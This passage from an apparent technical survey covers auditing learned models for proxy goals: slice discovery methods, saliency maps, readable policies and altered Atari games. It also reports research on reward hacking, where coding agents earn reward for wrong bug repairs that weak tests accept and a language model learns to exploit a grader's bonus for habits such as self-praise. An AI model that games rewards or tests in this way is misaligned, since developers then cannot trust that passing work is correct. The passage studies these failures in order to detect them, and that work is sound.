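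A repair that behaves differently from the known solution isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several good repairs. Counting only tasks where the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report reduced the 57.8% to 21.8%. Comparing repairs with the known solution was still essential, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of that solution, 31% of its passing "wrong" repairs turned out to be the correct repair.

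These figures measure only what the tests allow. To study what agents do, Rajan examined successful trajectories that other researchers had used to train a coding model. He set aside repairs identical to the known solution and tested 873 of the rest. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the known solution on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed those cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs that the tests had rewarded. The figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how he combined two models' reviews. In two other training sets, the corresponding rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labeled any of these training examples, and the samples covered only some of the software projects.

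Some faults were in the tasks themselves. In two tasks from the third training set, the tests checked only unrelated changes made alongside the real fix, so an agent could ignore the reported bug and still receive full reward.

Fixing the tests was hard to automate. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to reject the wrong repairs, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the known solution. A second model judged whether the new tests worked. In one version of the process, it marked seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later used a stricter procedure that ran every new test on both the wrong repair and the known solution, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the first training set.

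### Finding when a shortcut begins

A language model used as a grader can favor particular styles, like the reward models described earlier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such preferences so that they would know what a detector should find. They trained a small language model on medical questions and instruction following. One grader scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus for a chosen habit, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations they tried.

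For each of the six, the onset was defined as the first training step at which the total reward had risen well above the quality score and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers. A detection agent then received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from training, but not the separate quality scores. It compared early answers with late ones, looked for a habit that had spread, measured it, and narrowed down when it began.

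| Task | Habit with a bonus | Odds ratio with real success | Onset (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

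The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format habit. That habit spread gradually, and its onset could be as late as step 443 under other reasonable thresholds. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six shortcuts, which suggests that comparing stages of training matters. Every run in the table contained a shortcut, so these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

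The odds ratios come from the first 60 steps, before any of the shortcuts had taken hold. They compare how often each habit appeared in good and poor answers. In both tasks, habits with a higher ratio took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a habit along with the good answers that contain it. This is limited evidence from six runs, and even the highest ratio showed almost no association between habit and quality. The experiment didn't include a habit that accompanied nearly every success.

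### What successful episodes have in common

These audits look mainly for unearned reward. They start from warning signs such as a repeated score, access to a forbidden file, or a grade that a second judgment contradicts. An agent that does good work while pursuing a proxy may produce none of these signs. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, takes the typical approach of focusing on suspected hacking, overlong episodes and failures. Correct answers can also conceal a learned shortcut, because an agent can call a tool it doesn't need and still answer correctly (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Spurious Tool Use*, 2026).

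Little published work searches successful trajectories for confounded features. Wang and colleagues' odds ratio comes closest to measuring them, but they applied it to habits they had chosen in advance. *AgentOmnia* (2026) compares the behavior of successful and failed agents, which could produce a list of candidate features, but it uses the differences to refine the reward. If a behavior accompanies success only in the training environment, rewarding it would make the agent more likely to learn the proxy.

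Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more open-ended search. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find behaviors that became more or less common during training, such as adopting the persona of Napoleon. Of 29 descriptions based on groups of related SAE features, 26 helped language models distinguish play from early and late in training. In a test with people, though, many of the descriptions that had seemed useful were not. The search also targeted change over time, so it would miss a feature that accompanied success throughout training.

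Developers sometimes vary a feature that would otherwise stay fixed. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to its tools and gives it instructions. Xiaomi's developers trained MiMo-V2.6 with several harnesses because an agent trained with only one might learn strategies that depend on that harness's details. The model's average success rate on three unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% during training, although this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety. IQuest-Q1 made 35 tool-call errors in one long task. An agent built on the model traced such failures to training data that mostly used a single format for calling tools, and human experts reviewed its diagnosis. The model had lost a skill rather than misgeneralized a goal, but developers could have listed the fixed format as a possible confound before training.

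To build such a list, an auditor could record which task properties and actions appear in nearly all the episodes that an independent check confirms as successes. The rules for accepting tasks need the same attention, because they can create confounds just as level filters do. IQuest-Q1's developers rejected coding tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Xiaomi's developers required the relevant tests to fail before the known solution was in place. In tasks that meet either rule, the code always needs a change, so an agent that always changes something earns no less reward than one that first checks whether anything is wrong. The two would behave differently if a user reported a bug that didn't exist. This makes "always change the code" a candidate, but it isn't evidence that either model learned it.

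Developers have a good reason for these rules, since without them an idle agent could earn reward. Suppose the correct response in 5% of the tasks were to leave the code alone. An agent that always changed the code would lose an average of 0.05 points per episode, and an agent that did nothing would earn at most 0.05.

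## Grouping failures to find the feature behind them

An auditor who has a trained model can also study its mistakes. A model that relies on a proxy should do badly on examples where the proxy doesn't match the intended goal, so those mistakes will have something in common. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domino* that such models often make errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal.

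A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs with no drain. Given a trained model and a labeled dataset, *slice discovery* searches for slices where the model does badly, without a list of properties to check. A useful slice is also *coherent*, meaning a person could say what its members share. Sorting the examples by error isn't enough, because the hundred worst mistakes may have nothing in common.

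### How Domino groups and describes errors

Domino dates from 2022, and later researchers often compare their methods with it. It works in three steps.

1. **Embed.** A network called CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. CLIP does the same for text, so a photo of a snowy street gets an embedding near that of the word "snow".
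2. **Slice.** A *mixture model* assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference. For a slice of birds photographed on land, the subtraction should remove "bird" and leave "land".

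The second step chooses the groups that maximize

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ indicates membership in group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, correct label and prediction for example i. γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like. A large γ gives groups that each contain one kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy, even if the images in a group look quite different.

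Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a dataset, a model and at least one slice where the model was known to do badly. Some of these slices were rare in training and some had many wrong labels. In the *correlation slices*, the label's correlation with another property was between 0.2 and 0.8, and the model did badly on examples where one was present without the other.

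Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For correlation slices in photographs, its top description was the slice's name or a synonym 41% of the time, and the right name was among its top ten descriptions 55% of the time.

On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method, which sorted the examples by their correct label and the model's prediction. A likely reason is that when a model relies on one proxy, the examples of class A that it assigns to class B are mostly exceptions to the correlation. An auditor looking for confounds can sort examples this way in minutes, so it is worth doing before any clustering.

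### What later methods changed

Domino has no direct measure of coherence, and relies on the clustering to produce slices that make sense. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, made coherence part of what the search maximizes. They link each example to its nearest neighbors among the embeddings. A slice's *manifold compactness* is the average number of links from its members to other members. They then give each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that maximize

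Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise. The first sum favors mistakes, and the second favors examples that are neighbors of each other. The user sets α, the largest share of the n examples that the slice may contain.

This method outperformed Domino on every kind of slice across 886 of Domino's settings. For correlation slices, 47.4% of its ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slice, compared with 36.2% for Domino. On photos of celebrities, a model recognized blond hair in 76% of blond people but only 34% of a slice that turned out to be mostly blond men. The method needs only a loss for each example, so it isn't limited to classification. Yu and colleagues used it to find that a pedestrian and traffic-light detector did badly at night. An auditor could in principle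 apply it to an agent by using the return lost in each episode as the loss.

Domino's phrases can describe a group of errors accurately without giving their cause, because they come from CLIP, which has no access to how the model under study makes its decisions. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong, then explains each group by changing one predicted concept at a time and checking which changes would move examples out of the group. The explanation is therefore based on the model's own predictions, but few agents have such a layer of concepts to inspect.

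Konforti and colleagues also rank the slices, since a search can return more than anyone has time to study. Their ranking favors slices whose members look alike and share the same wrong answer, and it ranks very small ones lower. This is a sensible way to filter out noise, but a nearly complete confound leaves only a few exceptions, so the slice that reveals it may be small and rank low.

There is still little evidence for harder tasks. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to locating objects in images, notes that existing benchmarks mostly use image classification and simplified correlations.

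### When a proxy causes no errors

Slice discovery can't find a complete confound in data like the training data. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that runs to the end fails only by dying or getting stuck, so clustering its failures would produce a list of dangerous obstacles. Held-out levels from the same generator wouldn't help, since they share the confound. The strongest correlation in Domino's tests was 0.8, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle a complete confound.

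The most direct solution is to find or make examples where the confound doesn't hold, such as X-rays from a hospital that takes them before inserting drains. These examples must be new to the model. As Yu and colleagues explain, networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes on that data are poor evidence of how they will generalize. A large network may have memorized the few exceptions in its training data.

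#### Amplifying the bias

If the data contains some exceptions but the model gets most of them right, an auditor can train a second, cruder model that gets them wrong. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) do this in *FACTS* with heavy *weight decay*, a penalty that pushes the network toward simple rules. They assume that the proxy is easier to learn than the real task, so a network limited to simple rules will learn the proxy.

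To choose the size of the penalty, they try several and pick the one for which the network's probability for the correct label varies most within each class. High variance suggests that the class has split into examples that fit the proxy, which the network confidently gets right, and exceptions, which it confidently gets wrong. They then cluster each class separately, using both the crude network's predictions and CLIP embeddings.

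Yenamandra and colleagues tested this on datasets where 75% to 98% of the images with a given property had the same label. One was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. About 240 of its 4,795 training images are exceptions. Across the datasets, the share of the top ten images that belonged to the right slice was up to 35 percentage points higher than with earlier methods.

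If the data contained no exceptions, the crude network would make no errors, so there would still be nothing to cluster. The method also shows what a deliberately simple network relies on, which may differ from what the original model learned. Its slices therefore provide candidate features, and the auditor still has to test whether the original model relies on them.

#### Describing the missing examples in words

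In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers on examples that their dataset didn't contain. They trained the classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of images, then tested them on CLIP's embeddings of sentences. This works because such a classifier usually gives the same answer for a sentence as for a matching picture. The tester lists attributes, combines them into descriptions, and looks for the combinations that the classifier gets wrong.

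One of their experiments had a complete confound. The task was to name a shape, but every triangle in training was orange and every square was green. Zhang and colleagues then compared the accuracy that they predicted from text with the accuracy on real images:

| Description | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Green triangle | 16% | 6% |
| Orange square | 30% | 3% |
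| Pink triangle | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangle | 57% | 100% |

The text correctly identified the two combinations where color and shape disagree, and the images confirmed that the classifier was relying on color. When Zhang and colleagues ran Domino on data with the same distribution as the training set, it could find only slices present in that data.

The pink triangles show that relying on text alone can mislead. Zhang and colleagues count them as an error slice that the method correctly identified, because pink never appeared in training, but the classifier got 99% of the actual images right. The method also needs a classifier built on shared embeddings of images and text, and someone has to think of testing color. Properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture, are difficult to test this way.

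*FailureAtlas* (2025) applies a related approach to text-to-image models. It generates new test cases as it goes instead of searching a fixed set of examples, which makes it easier to isolate the attribute responsible for a failure. An auditor with a level generator can do the same by producing levels that were missing from training.

### How often people name the right feature

Most slice discovery methods give the user a set of examples and leave them to work out what the examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a model that detects objects in everyday photos and 60 slices of photos containing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino produced 20 of the slices, a similar method called PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the remaining 20 were random selections of the model's mistakes.

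Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 photos and described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

Johnson and colleagues then searched the dataset for photos that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the hypotheses, and 51% of these were correct.

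| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 photos that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Even random mistakes led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, so an auditor without special software can learn something by looking through mistakes.

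Hypotheses about coherent slices were no more likely to be correct. When a hypothesis about a Domino or PlaneSpot slice fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about those slices. People also described the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

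Johnson and colleagues suggest that slices mislead because the methods look for errors, so a slice may contain a group's failures and leave out its successes. Suppose a model detects 70% of stop signs, with or without snow. In 100 snowy photos of stop signs, it misses 30. If a method puts 20 of those 30 into a slice, the user sees 20 snowy photos, all of them failures, and concludes that the model performs poorly in snow. The conclusion is wrong even though the slice is coherent, because the model performs equally well without snow.

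### Checking a hypothesis on the complete slice

To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to find every example that fits the description, including those the model got right. This is easy if the data already records the property or if a short program can detect it, as with the text patterns described earlier. It is harder for a property such as "related to Muslims", because a search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss a comment about religious politics in Turkey.

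*Semantic slicing* uses a language model to label the whole dataset. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool for doing this. The user types a criterion such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, can add a few worked examples, and prompts a language model with it for every text. The auditor can then compare the studied model's accuracy on the texts labeled "yes" with its overall accuracy.

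Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 slices whose true members they knew. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which is high only if the tool finds most of the right texts and adds few wrong ones. The best version, in which a person helped write the question, averaged 76%. Labeling 6,000 comments for one slice cost $0.26 to $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

Even rough slices were often good enough to locate the problems. Seven of the 26 true slices had significantly lower accuracy than normal, and SemSlicer's versions identified all seven, with one false alarm. One of the seven was comments about women, even though no version of the tool scored above 43% on that slice. The false alarm was comments about gay people in a hate speech test set. The model's true accuracy on them was 71%, about average for that set, but its accuracy was only 64% on the comments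 SemSlicer selected.

A low score on the complete slice confirms that the model does badly there, but the cause could be another property that is common in that slice.

### Grouping an agent's failed episodes

For an agent in generated levels, the auditor often has a table of each level's properties and doesn't need embeddings. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) describes a simple method for this case, which compares the error rate for each value of each property with the overall rate. In a bank's customer data, for example, this means checking each type of job in turn. For an agent, the auditor can check how often it fails at each difficulty, with each background, and so on.

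Low return is too broad a definition of failure, because a CoinRun agent that dies or gets stuck scores nothing, just like one that runs past the coin. The recordings therefore need to show how each episode ended and where the agent was at the time. A timeout halfway along the level suggests that the agent got stuck, while a timeout at the end wall suggests that it ran past the coin.

#### An example with 1,000 levels

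In an invented example, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level plays 1,000 test levels. In 20 of them, the coin is off the direct route to the end, so these levels can distinguish seeking the coin from seeking the end. The agent always runs for the end, but sometimes touches the coin by accident on the way.

| Coin | Enemies | Levels | Died | Reached the end without the coin | Got the coin |
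|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Many | 294 | 70 | 0 | 224 |
| At the end | Few | 686 | 28 | 0 | 658 |
| Elsewhere | Many | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | Few | 14 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The agent fails in 70% of the levels where the coin is elsewhere and 10% of the others, which suggests that the coin's position affects whether it fails. An auditor who looked only for the largest group of failures would focus on enemies instead, because levels with many enemies account for 74 of the 112 failures, or about two thirds. The agent does have trouble with enemies, but that concerns its skill rather than its goal.

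That comparison requires a record of the coin's position. Without it, separating the failures by outcome still helps. In 12 of the failed episodes, the agent reached the end alive but scored nothing. Three of those 12 (25%) had many enemies, close to the 30% of all levels that do, so enemies don't explain these failures. Watching the 12 recordings takes a few minutes, and each shows the agent running past a coin.

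The successes are worth checking too, since the agent may sometimes have reached the coin by accident. It got the coin in 6 of the 18 distinguishing levels it survived. The invisible-coin test described earlier would show whether an agent that couldn't see the coin would get it as often.

With only 20 distinguishing levels, the 70% failure rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Testing the agent on another 200 generated levels with the coin off the route would reduce it to about 3 points. For an agent, this is the equivalent of checking the complete slice, and it needs no language model because the generator can produce as many members of the slice as the auditor wants.

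If only one of the 1,000 levels distinguished the feature from the intended goal, at most one failure would reveal the confound, and most clustering methods would treat that failure as noise.

#### Failure clustering in recent agent training

Several methods from 2026 group agents' failures, mainly to improve the agents' training. *DISEIL* (2026) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations, so that a person can demonstrate what the robot most needs to learn. In one task, Push-T, a robot arm must push a block into a target position. Clustering the failed attempts by their geometry produced three groups, which a separate step then named. In the first, the arm never made useful contact with the block. In the second, it pushed the block but abandoned it at the wrong angle. In the third, it brought the block to the right place but left it almost upside down.

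The first of these groups looks like a lack of skill. The third could be too, but a robot would also fail this way if its learned goal depended on the block's position and not its angle. Testing that would require demonstrations or starting positions that separate the two. The number of groups varied from one round of training to the next, so it isn't a property of the task.

*RMSWeb* (2026) trains agents that use websites. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task and looks for the last point where the situations matched but the agent's actions differed. A language model assigns each pair a type of failure, which helps narrow the search. Comparing runs this way would also help an auditor, because it holds many of the task's properties constant. But if the agent pursues a proxy in every run of a task, there may be no successful run to compare.

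In *PEARL* (2026), the training program clusters decisions from runs that earned less reward than a paired alternative. It separately collects decisions from the more successful runs and discards any cluster of failures that resembles a cluster of successes. This makes sense for training, because penalizing a behavior that often leads to success could do harm.

The same filter would be a mistake when looking for a learned goal. In the example above, the agent runs toward the end in its 888 successful episodes as well as in the 12 where it misses the coin. The filter would probably discard this behavior because it is so common among the successes, but it is the behavior the auditor needs to find. An auditor should instead keep the behaviors that appear in both groups and ask which of them would explain the 12 failures.

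## Using saliency maps and readable policies to see what an agent looks at

If an agent rarely fails, an auditor has few failures to group but can still examine what the agent's network responds to while it plays well. The usual tool is a *saliency map*, a colored layer drawn over an input image to show how much each part affects the model's output. Another approach is to build the policy from named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, so a person can read how it chooses an action.

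### Gradient maps and perturbation maps

Many game-playing agents have a network with two outputs. The policy output gives each action a score, z_a for action a, and actions with higher scores are more probable. The *value estimate* V predicts how much reward the agent will get from the current situation onward. The training algorithm uses V to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent doesn't use V to choose actions when it plays. An auditor can make a separate saliency map for each output.

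A *gradient map* measures how fast an output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. For pixel (i, j) of an image I, the maps for the value estimate and for one action's score are

G_V(i, j) = |∂V(I) / ∂I(i, j)|

G_a(i, j) = |∂z_a(I) / ∂I(i, j)|

These maps take little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. However, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, while objects in a game appear, move and disappear. The gradient can be close to zero for an object whose removal would change the output greatly.

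A *perturbation map* removes information from a small region and measures how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring the area around a pixel:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the image, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a mask with values near 1 around (i, j) and near 0 elsewhere. Blurring the ball in the game Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. The saliency for the policy and for the value estimate is then

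S_π(i, j) = ½ Σ_a [z_a(I) − z_a(Φ(I, i, j))]²

S_V(i, j) = ½ [V(I) − V(Φ(I, i, j))]²

A bright spot on the policy map means blurring that spot changes the action scores, but not necessarily how the agent acts. For example, if blurring raised the scores of all six actions by 1, S_π would be 3, but the probability of each action would stay the same. A bright spot on the value map means blurring that spot changes the predicted reward.

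Perturbation maps can also miss confounded features. Suppose a network predicts a reward of 10 if it detects a coin or a wall, and both are visible. Blurring either one leaves the prediction at 10 because the network still detects the other. Both objects therefore get a saliency of 0, even though blurring them together would reduce the prediction to 0.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents with a planted shortcut. They added pixels at the top of each game frame that showed which action an expert agent was most likely to take. Control agents saw random pixels there. Both kinds of agent learned to imitate the expert and scored at least as well as people. The researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games tested.

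The maps also helped 31 students compare two Breakout agents. After watching videos of the agents, 35.5% correctly picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. After they saw the same videos with maps, 58.1% did. This was an easy test, though, because the planted pixels were in a part of the screen irrelevant to playing the game. A proxy is harder to recognize on a map if it is an object that a good player would also watch.

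### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, for example, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle on the other side of the screen. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. They had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every 10 frames. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

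The researchers made saliency maps for agents that had learned to play from images. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were using everything that matters in the game. The maps showed that the opponent's paddle affected the output, but not whether the agent used it to aim the ball away from the opponent, as a good player might, or to find the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues had earlier mapped a different Pong agent, which beat the same opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, but not the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this opponent. But the agent had a memory, and their method blurs only the current frame, so the map wouldn't show whether the agent was following the ball from earlier frames, as it might have been.

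#### A policy built from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the reliance on the opponent by building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
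3. A *decision tree*, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on these quantities, selects the action.

The researchers first train a small neural network to do the third step and then convert it into a tree. In the Pong frame they examined, the tree's action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

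They then tested both the readable and image-based agents with the opponent invisible but still playing. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In the normal game, the readable agents averaged 17.2 and the image-based agents 16.4. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7.

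An invisible opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which could have confused the image-based agents. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. The opponent's paddle then no longer shows where the incoming ball is. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report that image-based agents' scores fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6 in this version. Agents trained on this version scored 18.1, so it isn't too hard to learn.

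To correct the readable agents, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents scored 17.5 on average in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to win.

These tests don't show what goal the original agents had learned. The agents might have learned to keep their paddle level with the opponent's, or to return the ball while using the opponent's paddle as evidence of where the ball was. In both cases they would rely on a confounded feature and fail when the opponent is hidden or stands still.

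Readable policies also depend on choices researchers make in advance. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects' positions from the game's memory, which few realistic environments would make available, and selected the relations themselves. Without those relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games. The researchers' concepts also don't cover the layout of a maze. Sparse autoencoders can search for concepts inside an existing network, but someone still has to work out what each concept represents.

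A readable agent is also a different agent from the one trained on images. Its tree can suggest what the image-based agent relies on, but the Pong researchers still needed the altered games to check.

### Games that are no harder for people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) applied similar tests to many more games using HackAtari, software that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory as they run. By then HackAtari had over 224 variations, including one that stops all the cars in Freeway, a game about crossing a road.

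Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that shouldn't make a game harder for people. In a harder game, the added difficulty could explain a drop in an agent's score. They argue that if people do at least as well as before and the agent does much worse, the agent had learned to depend on something the task doesn't require.

They tested agents from several training methods on 17 games. To compare the agents with people, they also recruited human players, giving the number as 128 in the methods and 134 in the results. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 games and slightly lower in Bank Heist, with a larger drop in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze layout.

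The image-based agents did much worse on most of the changed games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, though its average across all the changed games was still above the human reference score. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%.

The contrast between people and agents is probably somewhat exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People also played the changed version last, so practice could have raised their scores.

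A drop alone doesn't show that an agent was pursuing a proxy. The earlier HackAtari experiments included agents trained on the changed games, which helps separate possible causes. The agents in this table were trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. The human averages come from small groups, some with as few as three people.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on the changed game | People, original | People, changed game |
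|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Only the Pong result has a tested explanation involving a confounded feature. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without monkeys, agents have to climb to earn anything, and they scored nothing even when they trained on that version. Their scores dropped because they had never learned to climb and the reward had favored punching. Delfosse and colleagues think the Ms. Pac-Man agents had memorized a pattern of movement instead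 of learning to navigate. In Freeway, the new colors may have made the cars harder for the network to recognize.

### The end wall in CoinRun

Saliency maps for CoinRun suggested a proxy that fit only one of the network's two outputs. To find out why their agents ran past the coin, Langosco and colleagues first examined the value estimate. They compared its average over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

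To find out what raised the estimate at the end, Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of it. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which made "go to the wall" a plausible learned goal. The maps also sometimes highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers couldn't reliably tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate, and some buzzsaws appeared to raise it, although they kill the agent. They therefore looked only at the size of the effect, and concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin but the coin might matter too.

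The permeable-wall test described earlier ruled out the wall as the policy's goal. If its 114 trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on how often the agent would stop at the wall is about 2.6%. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, then fell as the agent kept going. The value estimate therefore fitted a goal of reaching the wall, even though the policy fitted a goal of moving right.

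The high value estimate at the wall was accurate in training because an agent beside the wall was about to touch the coin. An auditor who maps only the value estimate could easily mistake a feature that predicts reward, such as the wall, for the policy's goal.

A policy map might not have revealed the answer either. An agent that always moves right still needs to see obstacles to jump over them, so the map would probably highlight them. But if the agent moves right whatever is on the screen, the map can't highlight any object as the reason.

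### Testing explanations based on maps

Checks as thorough as the one with the permeable wall are unusual. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers in which researchers had used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behavior. Only three had support from further experiments. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

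Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior this produces. Someone can then change the game and test whether the prediction holds. They did this for three claims, using versions of two Atari games in which they could set the position of every object.

The first claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often make a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The saliency still didn't follow the tunnel properly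 when they also moved the ball and paddle. The agent may have learned something about tunnels in particular places, but the map doesn't support a general skill of aiming at them.

The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. The agent might have learned to use the score to choose its route. To test this, the researchers fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, often because it died early, so its play did depend on the display. But the display's saliency followed almost the same course in every condition, so it couldn't be used to predict which changes would do the most harm.

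Enemies in Amidar also seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a weak correlation between distance and saliency (−0.28). But when the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04 and none was statistically significant, so the impression people got from the maps was wrong.

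These experiments covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often such claims are false in general.

### Planted signals and false alarms

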